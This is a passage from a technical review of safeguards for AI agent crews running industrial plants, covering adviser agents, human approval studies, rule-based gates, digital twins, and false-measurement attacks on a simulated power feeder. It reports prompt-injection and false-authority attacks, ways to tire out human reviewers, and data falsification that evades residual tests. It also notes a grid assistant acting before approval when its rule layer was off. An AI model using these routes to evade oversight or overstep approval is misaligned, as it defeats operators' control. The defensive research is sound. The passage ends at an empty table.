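If the guardrails missed actions described in prose, that could explain why they failed to help, but not why losses increased. It also wouldn't explain how a prose description led to a valve being opened. If one agent's prose persuaded another agent to request the action in the proper form, the guardrails should have checked that second request. If the simulator carried out an action that its own rules had never classified, the fault lies in the simulator. In a real plant, engineers can rule out the second possibility by letting agents act only through tool calls with fixed fields, so that an unrecognisable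 action has no effect.

The replay experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because each recorded attack ran only in the setting it came from. Comparing settings therefore also means comparing different messages. Running the same recordings with and without guardrails would be a much better test, and the benchmark's software already allows it.

### What the adviser changed

The same subtraction gives the effect of adding the adviser.

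| Settings compared | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal start, guardrails off | −8.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Normal start, guardrails on | −19.4 | +9.8 |
| Leak, guardrails off | +16.7 | −7.5 |
| Leak, guardrails on | 0 | −11.1 |
| Average | −2.8 | −3.4 |

On average, the adviser's effect was small, nearly the same for both models, and well within sampling error. Lee and colleagues consider this effect their more important finding, based on the second row, where the adviser helped GPT-5.4 mini and seemed to hurt Claude Haiku. The pattern looks almost reversed in the other rows. The adviser lowered Claude Haiku's losses in three of the four comparisons, and GPT-5.4 mini's worst result in the whole experiment, 40.3%, came with an adviser present.

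GPT-5.4 mini's rise of 16.7 points in the leak is slightly larger than its margin of 15. An adviser might do harm there, for example by prolonging the discussion while the reactor loses coolant. But with 16 comparisons across the two tables, about one would exceed its margin by chance even if no defence had any effect.

Lee and colleagues explain the second row using the session logs, in which the Claude Haiku adviser approved a substantial fraction of the requests that relied on false authority, while the GPT-5.4 mini adviser vetoed such requests. They give no numbers. An adviser that approves these requests could be worse than none if the crew treats its approval as independent confirmation, since the same model has read the same misleading message twice. Xie and colleagues' teams with built-in reviewers failed in a similar way and adopted the planted error. Still, Lee and colleagues' explanation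 doesn't account for the three settings in which Claude Haiku did better with the adviser.

Some attacks were attempts to persuade the crew to override the adviser, and 29.7% of these sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 31.2% against Claude Haiku ended in a loss. These figures are weak evidence about overrides because the researchers ran the same strategies in every setting, and about half of the sessions had no adviser.

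### A stand-in for the human supervisor

A program with fixed rules stands in for the human supervisor, and Lee and colleagues state that it is not a model of an operator. The program lets them observe whether agents submit high-impact actions for approval, how the agents justify those actions, and whether they try to bypass approval.

Fresh attacks on this step were among the more successful ones. GPT-5.4 mini lost more than a third of the time and Claude Haiku about half the time. In replay, these two models each lost 3 of 14 such sessions, Gemma lost 2 and Qwen lost 1. A person might do better or worse than the program. Unlike the program, a person can get tired or be swayed by a confident explanation, but can also notice that a request makes no sense or phone the plant manager to ask whether the order is real.

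### How well people screen an agent's requests

The largest test of human approval concerns coding agents, whose users see an approval prompt before the agent runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked with its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

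The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a plant operator would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would surely include changes to a chemical plant's setpoints.

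People did considerably better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions as they came up let through 96 of the 238 that exceeded the agent's task, or 40%. Each participant faced several such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one, and people who keep seeing bad requests may stay more alert. The supervisor of a crew that behaves well for months would be in a position closer to that of Anthropic's testers. In the study's initial sample of 94 participants, people who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved actions one by one.

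Approving more actions can make a person less effective at it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred, and argues that the first can be safer because the reviewer still reads each request. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a reviewer with few requests catches 17% of the dangerous ones and a reviewer with many catches 5%. If a filter forwards a dangerous action to the first reviewer with probability q, the first arrangement catches more when

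q × 17% > 5%, or q > 29%

Even a poor filter would be better than forwarding everything. Neither arrangement would be good, since the better one stops at most one dangerous action in six.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to tire out human reviewers or give them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who can make a crew send its supervisor many trivial requests may not need to persuade the crew of anything else.

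### Evidence from experts and control rooms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. No published study appears to have measured it in plant operators who must approve or reject wrong advice from an automated system under time pressure, which is the case that matters most here. The available evidence comes from related cases and is conflicting.

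Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced people too, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were simulated. The first ten were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the 40 main cases that followed had wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

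Automation bias may still be weaker in real work than in most experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies, nine of which found the bias. In the four that did not, experts did a task from their own work. Many of the other nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake.

The effect of time pressure is uncertain. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that when the automated system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 44% under high pressure and 31% under low pressure. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level of pressure. Most participants failed to correct the errors even when they had more time.

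A military case is a closer parallel to a control room. In 2003, during the Iraq War, operators of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the operators had the final decision on firing in both cases and trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators named automation bias as a factor and found it pervasive among Patriot operators at the time. The operators were trained and their decisions mattered, so lack of expertise or incentive can't fully explain automation bias. But we can't tell from two disasters how often operators rejected a wrong signal.

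Experiments in nuclear simulators are more encouraging. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway in 1991, researchers gave plant operators a rule-based diagnostic adviser in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that the operators' diagnoses improved. But we can infer little from an overall improvement about how the operators responded when the adviser was wrong.

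An earlier synthesis of studies had concluded that more automation makes people better at routine work and worse at coping when the automation fails. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this prediction with expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, and reported no such trade-off. This is a good reason not to apply the coding figures directly to control rooms. It's weaker evidence about language models, which, unlike older automation, can give a fluent, specific justification for a wrong action.

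Such experiments are rare, partly because there are few licensed operators. Researchers often use stand-ins. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) cites a test of nuclear decision support that used 32 graduate students. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments to develop a method for using novices, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators to validate the findings.

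Adding a second person may not help much. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants who were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system's output performed better than those who weren't.

### What the approver needs to see

Human approval fails partly because requests don't always show what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files, and human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A plant supervisor who sees only "set inlet valve to 40%" similarly can't tell from the request what the change would do.

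Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of single commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections surely concern taste or efficiency, not danger. But a reviewer can judge the steps of a plan against its purpose, so a crew might do better to submit a whole recovery plan than individual valve movements. Software would then have to block any later action that departs from the plan. Without such a block, the approval may have no effect. When its rule layer was off, the assistant for the Greek power grid acted before receiving approval in every run that required it.

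Rejecting a request should also take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra effort. Approval consoles could offer options besides approving and rejecting. In the air-traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers can modify a recommendation, check it with pilots or colleagues, or temporarily switch off the function that produced it.

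Better explanations from the agents are a less promising remedy. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a patient-monitoring experiment in which wrong predictions caused people's performance to collapse, even when they could see data that contradicted the predictions.

CISA and its partners advise owners to train staff to check AI output against other sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and the operators' own senses. These checks can verify claims about the plant's current state, but they can't confirm what a requested setpoint change will do. To judge whether 72 °C is safe for the tank, the supervisor needs a prediction of the change's effect that doesn't come from the agent requesting it.

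## Rule-based checks between the agents and the plant

When a gate sits between the agents and the plant's controllers, the agents can't write to the controllers directly. They send the gate a request with fixed fields, and the gate checks it against rules that engineers wrote beforehand. The gate doesn't read the conversation behind the request, so an attacker doesn't change the rules by convincing every agent that the plant manager has approved a change. The authority classes in the nuclear control room and the selectors in the dairy barn work on the same principle.

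The attacker can still influence which permitted action the crew requests. If the gate accepts any setpoint from 65 to 74 °C, it will block a manipulated agent's request for 95 °C but allow a request for 74 °C.

### One request for the heated tank

An agent wants to raise the heated tank's setpoint from 70 to 72 °C. A gate could handle the request as follows:

1. It checks the form. The request must name a known action and an existing tank, and give a number in the right unit.
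2. It reads the temperature, water level and operating mode from the controllers, not from the agent's message.
3. It checks the rules. The setpoint must be between 65 and 74 °C, the water must cover the heating element, and the agent must have permission to change setpoints in the current mode.
4. It runs a model of the tank forward and compares the predicted temperature with the limits.
5. If every check passes, it writes the new setpoint. Otherwise it writes nothing, sends the agent a list of the violated limits and alerts an operator.

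A request for 95 °C would fail at step 3. If the engineers had forgotten to set a range, step 4 could still catch the request, but only if the prediction runs far enough ahead. The tank heats slowly, so the water would take about 21 minutes to reach the 85 °C trip. A one-minute prediction would end at 70.7 °C and show no problem.

When a check rejects an agent's proposed setpoint, the old one stays in force. This is reasonable in normal operation, but during a fault the old setpoint may be part of the problem. Engineers therefore need to choose a different fallback for faults in advance, such as switching the heater off.

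### What the wording of a command leaves out

A filter that reads only the command can't always be right, because the same command can be safe or dangerous depending on conditions at the machine. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" sent to a machine behind a light curtain, a set of light beams that detects a person reaching in. The command is safe when the curtain is clear but dangerous when something interrupts the beams, because the machine must then stand still.

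The proof takes a few lines. Let q be the probability that the filter allows the command. The text is identical in both cases, so q is too. The filter is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and with probability 1 − q when something interrupts it. Over the two cases,

expected number of correct answers = q + (1 − q) = 1

A filter that always gives the same answer to the same text is therefore wrong in exactly one of the two cases. A more capable model would do no better, because the text doesn't contain the fact that determines the right answer.

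The study's method, called an answerability audit, checks whether a model receives the information it needs before anyone blames its reasoning. The study uses 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two plant states that require opposite answers. For example, the rules allow switching on the mixing tank's heater at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. Four language models, each working alone, judged every case five times, and each model's most frequent answer counted. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs each model got right in both states.

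| Model | Command only | Command and rules | Command, rules and plant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The three successes without the plant state were luck. The model received identical prompts for both cases, and its answers varied between repetitions.

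Three of the models improved when given the plant state, and they responded to its actual values. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, Mistral Small correctly reversed both answers in 14 pairs and Qwen in 11. Llama denied 94% of the test cases even with full information.

Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading here. Across all 50 test cases, which include the 15 pairs, Mistral Small denied every command when it had only the text and scored 66%, while the smaller Mistral model allowed every command and scored 34%. Neither could tell safe cases from unsafe ones, and their scores differed only because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe.

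A model can detect some other hazards from the command text. To reject a speed above the permitted maximum, it needs only the command and the permitted range. When the researchers supplied the ranges, the smaller Mistral model denied 32 of 35 out-of-range commands, up from 8 without them. General-purpose safety filters, which flag harmful text, were a poor substitute for these rules. Llama-Guard 3 flagged 4 of the 35 commands. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 27, but it also flagged 26 of 49 harmless commands.

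A short program that applied the rules to the plant state got all 15 pairs right. The same rules had supplied the expected answers, so this isn't independent evidence of safety. But the best language model missed two pairs even with all the necessary information in its prompt, so there is still good reason to leave such decisions to a program.

The scores are weak evidence of how the gate would perform with other models or plants. Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and most of the rules, the state values were complete and up to date, and no command ran on a real or simulated machine. A real gate would also have to deal with changes after its check. Someone could reach through the light curtain just after the gate approves a command, so the controller must keep its own interlock.

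### Testing an action on a digital twin

Whether it's safe to disconnect a power line depends on where the power goes instead, so checking against fixed ranges isn't enough. *TwinGridShield* therefore calculates the result on a digital twin before it releases an action. The twin represents a standard test grid with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 lines. An agent can ask to change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off part of the load or do nothing.

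The gate releases action a in grid state x only if the request is well formed and

f(x, a) ∈ S

Here f(x, a) is the state that the twin predicts, and S is the set of safe states. In a safe state the grid is in one piece, no line carries more than its rating, the generators are within their limits, and no more than a set amount of load is cut off. If two parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, carry 60 megawatts each, opening one would put 120 on the other, and the predicted state would be outside S. The gate would then leave the grid unchanged, list the violated limits, and pass the case to an operator or a separately certified controller.

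In 1,000 trials, a random generator standing in for an agent proposed 461 unsafe actions. A check of the request's format stopped none of them, and a text filter that looked for visible signs of an attack let 250 through. The rule-based gate blocked all 461 and rejected no safe actions, and 95% of its decisions took less than half a millisecond.

The zero mainly confirms that the software follows its own rule, because the gate's model and limits also determined which actions counted as unsafe. In a more informative experiment, the gate kept its original model while the true loads or line ratings differed from it. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate released under those conditions.

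| Size of the error | Loads differ at random, up to this size | True line ratings lower by this amount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Random load errors partly cancel out, but optimistic line ratings all err in the same direction. The exact figures depend on the lines' spare capacity, and a grid with more of it would probably have fewer unsafe releases. In this experiment, each line's rating was 35% above its normal flow or 25 megawatts, whichever was higher. If the true rating is 20% lower, the headroom can be as small as 8%, since 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08.

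A safety margin would help if engineers knew roughly how large the error could be. If the stated ratings might be 20% too high, the gate could test every action against 80% of the stated rating. It would then catch overloads that the inflated ratings would allow, but it would also reject some safe actions when the ratings were correct.

The rule can also block helpful actions when the grid is already in an unsafe state. Suppose a line carries 130% of its rating and an action would reduce this to 105%. The predicted state is still outside S, so the gate rejects the action and the line stays at 130%. A gate for emergencies would need a rule that accepts partial improvements. The experiment with wrong loads and ratings excluded cases that began in an unsafe state, so it doesn't show how often this problem would arise.

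### Permissions that an action uses up

A digital twin tests requests against the plant's current state, not against what has already happened. If an operator approves one setpoint change and an agent requests it twice, the second request may look just as safe on the twin, although nobody approved it. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, track this history with a Petri net, a model in which tokens stand for things such as approvals and remaining budget. An action can happen only if the tokens it needs are available.

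Imagine that the crew may change the tank's setpoint twice per shift, and that each change needs an operator's approval.

| Event | Outcome | Approval tokens left | Budget tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shift starts | | 0 | 2 |
| 1. The operator approves a change | Adds an approval token | 1 | 2 |
| 2. An agent requests the change | Accepted; uses one token of each kind | 0 | 1 |
| 3. A prompt injection leads the agent to request another change | Rejected; no approval token | 0 | 1 |

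The rejection in the third step doesn't depend on how the injected message is worded. The number of approval tokens can't fall below zero, so at any point in the shift

approvals given − changes made ≥ 0

A simple "approved" flag wouldn't guarantee this, because an agent could use it repeatedly. For conditions that should work like a flag, such as the tank not being under maintenance, the gate checks for the token without removing it. A token can also carry details, so that an approval for 72 °C doesn't cover 74 °C.

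In the full design, a request must pass four checks. Software matches it to a known action, a separate validator checks its values, the Petri net checks the tokens, and a supervisor checks what could happen next. The supervisor is a precomputed table of the actions permitted in each state. It is needed because the gate can't block some events, such as an equipment failure or the end of a process that runs by itself once started. The table excludes any action after which such events alone could lead to a forbidden state.

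Gu and Zhu applied the method to software releases, not an industrial plant. In their example, no new version was allowed to go live during a freeze, a period that follows an incident. Once a rollout had started, it finished by itself, even if a freeze began in the meantime. They calculated that no safe supervisor could therefore allow any release. Splitting the rollout into two steps solved this, because the gate could still block the final publication. A chemical batch that nobody can stop after mixing could pose the same problem. The gate would have to block the mixing unless engineers added a way to stop the reaction.

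The tests simulated attacks with a scripted program instead of a language model. The program sometimes tried to release software without approval, either because of an injected instruction or through an ordinary mistake in the order of steps. The gate prevented every unauthorised release, and every run still completed its task. A classifier that blocked 90% of injected requests allowed unauthorised releases in about 15% of runs even without an attack, because it couldn't detect ordinary mistakes.

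Refusals take time, however, because the agent has to make another call to try again. In one calculated case, the agent was very likely to request a release after the tests but before the security scan. The most permissive safe supervisor caused about 24 extra refusals on average, while a supervisor that required the scan first caused about one. At the two or three seconds per call measured in the mixing-unit and reactor tests, 24 refusals would delay a plant crew by about a minute.

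The safety proof also holds only if the Petri net matches the real system. The tokens must be correct at the start, the software must match each request to the right action, and the list of forbidden states must be complete. Every outside event must also reach the gate, and no action may bypass it, as one could if an agent had a second login to the tank's controller.

### Forecasting the effect of an intervention

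A digital twin needs a physical model of the plant. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, use a general forecasting model instead, Google's TimesFM, with data from an experimental water-treatment plant. When TimesFM predicts that the level in a tank will rise above 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposes three ways to drain it, each with a rate and a duration. Software discards proposals that would add water or that exceed the limits on rate and duration. For the rest it estimates

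new level = forecast level − drain rate × min(t + 1, duration)

where t counts the time steps from zero. Draining 40 mm per step for ten steps lowers the forecast by 40 mm at the first step and by 400 mm from the tenth step on. The system picks the proposal with the lowest peak level, or only monitors the tank if none improves on doing nothing.

This simulation can't veto any proposal that has passed the earlier checks, because all of those proposals drain water and the formula always predicts a lower level. The simple rule before the simulation blocks proposals to add water. According to Gopali and colleagues, the language model sometimes proposed adding water, and the system executed none of these proposals. They don't report how many of the 16 rejected proposals would have added water.

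The checks as described also set no lower limit on the water level. A proposal to drain 50 mm per step for 24 steps would lower a forecast of 1,100 mm to −100 mm, which is physically impossible, but the system could still choose it because its peak is low.

The paper reports that the system prevented 5 breaches of the 1,000 mm limit in 15 trials, compared with 4 and 2 when two conventional neural networks made the forecasts. But many trials had no predicted breach to prevent:

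| Forecasting model | Trials with a predicted breach | Breaches counted as prevented |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM network | 4 | 4 |
| TCN network | 6 | 2 |

The three forecasters predicted different numbers of times the tank would go over the limit, so their counts of prevented breaches aren't comparable. A breach counted as prevented if the adjusted forecast stayed below 1,000 mm. The trials didn't drain a tank in a real or simulated plant, so they don't show whether any of the interventions would have worked. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line formula leaves out effects such as changes in inflow, and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

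### Judging advice against a plant description

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing an agent's advice before anyone connects the agent to a plant. It is not a live gate, and its first release reports no results for any model, but it is useful here because its checks cover more than those of the three gates.

An agent's advice becomes a structured record with the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the agent's level of authority. A program compares the record with a plant profile, a set of files that describes the equipment, hazards and procedures. It checks whether

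- the record is complete and valid;
- the evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant state;
- the record addresses the hazard that matters for the decision;
- the agent's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action;
- the predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any of these checks gets no score. Records that pass get a weighted score, in which evidence and understanding of the hazard count for 15% each, permission and usefulness for 20% each, and physical consequences for 30%. If the framework used only the weighted score, a forbidden action with perfect marks elsewhere would still score 80%.

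The framework judges the diagnosis and the action separately. An agent may correctly identify a loss of cooling and then recommend something it has no authority to do. It may also fail to find the cause but sensibly ask for another measurement. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" therefore count as valid actions, and in one distillation-column case escalation is required. An agent's authority can shrink when the evidence gets worse, but the agent can't gain authority by claiming to need more.

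The profile or the evaluator's settings also fix how far ahead the consequence check must predict. The agent can't shorten this period, so it couldn't get a request for 95 °C in the heated tank approved by using a one-minute prediction.

Two profiles exist so far, one for a stirred-tank reactor and one for a distillation column, both from the same project. Misra and colleagues warn that missing procedures or wrong safety limits in a profile can produce misleading verdicts. Someone other than its creators should review each profile, especially if a live gate will use the same rules.

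### What a gate can't catch

A gate only responds to requests. If a crew fails to ask for cooling water during a coolant leak, the gate has nothing to reject. An attacker could exploit this by distracting the crew instead of persuading it to do something forbidden. The water-treatment system has a similar gap. It asks for proposals only when it predicts a breach, but if every proposal fails, it falls back on monitoring. *ADMITBench* can penalise an unsafe delay, but only if the agent submits a record to judge. Protection against inaction has to come from something that works without a request, such as the plant's separate safety system or a timer that alerts an operator.

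Rules also miss hazards that nobody wrote down. If the heated tank's gate had only an upper limit, it would accept a setpoint too low to clean the pipes. *TwinGridShield* uses a simplified grid model without voltages, so it couldn't detect the high voltages that were the main problem in the GridAnchor study's rural grid. Gu and Zhu point out that their guarantee doesn't cover harmful content inside a permitted action, or a person's approval of something malicious.

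A gate can't correct errors in its own model. Engineers could gradually find a wrong line rating or heating rate by comparing the gate's predictions with what the plant does after each accepted action, but some unsafe actions may already have gone through by then. The comparison also depends on accurate measurements. If the gate uses the same faulty thermometer as the agents, it will get the tank's temperature wrong too.

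## False measurements that mislead both the agents and the gate

Suppose the heated tank's thermometer reads 10 degrees low. An agent sees 70 °C and requests a setpoint of 74 °C. Because the gate relies on the same faulty reading, it predicts 74 °C, which is within its limits, and approves the request. The water ends up at 84 °C, one degree below the trip temperature.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance*, by Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas (not the Xia who worked on the Stuttgart production line), calls this a shared-evidence failure. The paper defines it as a case in which corrupted measurements or records lead a gate to approve an action that breaks the plant's true limits. This can happen even when the gate's rules are entirely correct and nobody intended the corruption. TwinGridShield's unsafe releases under wrong line ratings were accidental failures of this kind.

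### A power feeder with a hidden true state

Qianxue Xia studied the problem on a simulated feeder, a local network that carries electricity from a substation to customers. The feeder was a standard 123-node test network with 26 solar installations added. Solar output raises the local voltage, so operators sometimes hold back some of the output to keep the voltage within its limit of 105% of the nominal value, written as 1.050. Each request was to release the held-back output of two to five installations.

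Two simulations ran side by side. One was the true grid, which neither the gates nor the agents had access to. The other was the operator's digital twin, which relied on measurements and on network records that could be wrong. Approved requests were checked against the true grid to determine whether they had been safe. The test was deliberately hard because every request would bring the highest voltage close to the limit. Safe requests brought it to between 1.040 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

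In the main attack, the adversary controlled all the data that the solar installations sent through their vendors' cloud services. It also knew the operator's model and measurements, but it couldn't alter the utility's own sensors or the customers' smart meters. This is a strong attacker, but control of the cloud channel is plausible because a 2025 study cited in the paper disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors.

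### Why false readings can look consistent

A utility measures voltage at only some points on a feeder, so it uses state estimation, a calculation that finds the voltages and power flows that best fit the available readings and forecasts, with more weight on the accurate ones. To find bad readings, operators run statistical tests on the residuals, the gaps between each reading and the value the estimate implies for it.

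These tests need redundancy. If the tank had two equally good thermometers reading 70 and 60 °C, the best estimate would be 65 °C, and residuals of 5 degrees would reveal a problem. With a single thermometer, the estimate always equals the reading, so the residual is zero however wrong the reading is.

Most of the solar installations' readings are close to the single-thermometer case, because little else on the feeder measures the same quantities accurately. If a typical installation's reported output were false by 100 kilowatts, the estimate of that output would move by about 99 kilowatts, leaving a residual of only 1 kilowatt.

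The paper's first proposition states the general case. Let a be the list of errors in the readings. For small errors,

shift in the estimate = K × a

change in the residuals = S × a

The matrices K and S depend on the network and its instruments. If S × a is zero and K × a is not, the residual tests give the same results as they would with unaltered data, but the gate evaluates the request as if the grid were in a different state. Power engineers have known since at least 2009 that coordinated false readings can pass such tests. The new question was how a gate for agents' actions behaves when this happens. For a related reason, the GridAnchor checks by Bahi and Masrur did worst on outdated messages.

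The attacks on the feeder left small traces. They typically raised the main test statistic by 0.9, but an alarm required a rise of about 30. The largest change to any solar installation's reported voltage was typically about half a percent.

### Adding the predicted rise to a separate reading

The remedy is to repeat the safety calculation with a reading that the attacker can't reach. Before it approves a request, the improved gate reads smart meters at the points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise, and requires at each of them that

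meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary gate | Gate with a separate meter |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage before the action | 1.030 (estimate) | 1.042 (meter) |
| Predicted rise | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Predicted voltage after the action | 1.042 | 1.054 |
| Limit | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| Decision | Approve | Reject |

A simpler gate could reject the request whenever the estimate and the meter disagree. This would catch the attack in the table, where the gap is 0.012, but could miss a smaller falsification that still changes the decision. Suppose the estimate is 1.037 and the meter shows 1.040. The meters in the experiment had typical errors of 0.3%, so a gap of 0.003 is unremarkable. Adding the rise of 0.012 to the meter reading gives 1.052, which is over the limit, so a gate that checks this sum would still reject the request.

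The meter's own error and any error in the predicted rise remain. If the meter reads 0.003 too low and the twin predicts a rise that is 0.001 too small, a request that passes could bring the true voltage to 1.054. The paper proves that the excess at a metered point can't be larger than these two errors combined, however false the solar data are. The proof doesn't cover points without a meter.

The full version of the gate adds a trial step. It first carries out a quarter or half of the request and compares the change in the meter readings with the twin's prediction.

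### What each gate approved

The experiment had 1,654 requests, some with honest data and others with false data or wrong records. The false-data attack covered 147 unsafe requests. With honest data, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of them.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate: twin and residual tests | 95% | 3% |
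| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Predicted rise added to fresh readings from the solar installations | 82% | 18% |
| Comparison of four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Predicted rise added to the four meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, with the trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin did badly because the attacker knew its size and lowered the estimate a little further. Asking the solar installations for fresh readings didn't help much, since the attacker could falsify those too. The trial step made almost no difference because this attack falsified the starting voltage and left the predicted rise nearly intact, so the trial showed nothing unusual.

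The improved gate's 3.1% has a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 7.3%. The gate rejected 22% of safe requests, but every safe request in the test was within 1% of the limit. Without the trial step, it rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. A utility whose requests are usually further from the limit would see far fewer false rejections. It would still face a delay, because reading smart meters on demand takes minutes.

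With more meters, the gate approved fewer unsafe requests but rejected more safe ones, because each extra meter adds another chance for an ordinary measurement error to cross the limit. With one meter, it approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% and rejected 37%.

Without the trial step, the gate's unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15% when it read the meters at the points with the highest estimated voltage instead of those with the largest predicted rise. The attacker could lower the estimate at the critical point and so keep the gate from reading the meter there.

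### Why the estimator made poor use of the same meters

Qianxue Xia compared two gates that use the four meter readings, after adjusting both to reject about the same share of safe requests. The gate that added the predicted rise to the readings approved 8% of unsafe requests. The gate that fed the readings into the state estimator approved 32%, although an engineer might naturally choose this design because the estimator exists to combine measurements.

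The estimate is a compromise between all the inputs. The four genuine readings were combined with many false ones that the estimator treated as about equally accurate, so they typically undid only 16% of the attack's effect at the metered points. In the invented example, the estimate would move from 1.030 to about 1.032. Adding the rise gives 1.044, and the gate still approves the request. In the separate check, a single meter in the right place can block the request regardless of the other data.

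The estimator did much better when it gave the solar installations' data far less weight, approving 10% of unsafe requests, a rate not significantly different from the separate check's. But the operator has to know in advance which channel to distrust. When only a few readings were false, because the attacker controlled just the data of the installations making the request, the reweighted estimator approved unsafe requests at a rate 8 percentage points lower than the separate check did.

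### Attacks adapted to the improved gate

The 3.1% comes from attacks aimed at the ordinary gate. In another experiment, the attacker knew the improved gate's rules and settings, including which meters it would read, and chose the most promising of 18 candidate attacks for each request.

The first version of the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. Its starting voltage came from independent meters, but the twin still predicted the voltage rise from the solar installations' own data, so an attacker could make the rise look smaller than it would be. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the output limits that the operator had set, which the attacker can't change.

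On a fresh set of cases, the corrected gate approved 20% of unsafe requests when the attack was adapted to it, and 11% when the attack was the one best suited to the ordinary gate. Adapting the attack therefore added about 9 points, and the rest of the gap between 20% and 3.1% must come from other differences between the two experiments. The gate with the enlarged estimator approved 78% under attacks adapted to it.

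Most of the violating requests that the corrected gate approved would exceed the limit only slightly. Of the requests that would exceed it by more than 0.5%, the gate approved 1.7%, compared with 43% for the enlarged estimator. But a different attacker might find something more effective than the 18 candidates, so the 20% is not a worst case.

### Wrong records without an attacker

Errors in the network records caused shared-evidence failures even without an attack. A feeder has three phases, which are separate live conductors, and the records list which one each customer uses. If the records list the wrong phase for an installation, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. The smart meters don't fully solve this, because the gate uses the same records to decide which phase a meter is on.

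With such a label error, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The check with separate smart meters reduced this to 28%. The meters were independent of the attacker, but the check still relied on the phase that the clerk had entered wrongly. The trial step reduced approvals to 12%. It was useless against false solar data but helped here because it tests the predicted rise itself.

### Agents that could check for themselves

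These results don't depend on who made the requests. To test whether language models would detect the false data, Qianxue Xia had three models from 2026 decide on the requests: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each worked as a single agent. It could run the state estimator and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters, and try part of a request. It then had to approve the request in full or in part, reject it, or escalate it. Every tool output was tagged with its source.

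The agents did not fail as the ordinary gate did, although Xia had expected them to because they saw the same estimate and twin. They read smart meters in 89% to 100% of the episodes without being told to, and when the meters showed higher voltages than the estimate, they reduced, rejected or escalated the request. The table gives the number of unsafe requests that ended with the voltage over the limit. The script in the second column relies only on the estimate and the twin.

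| Condition | Trusting script | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
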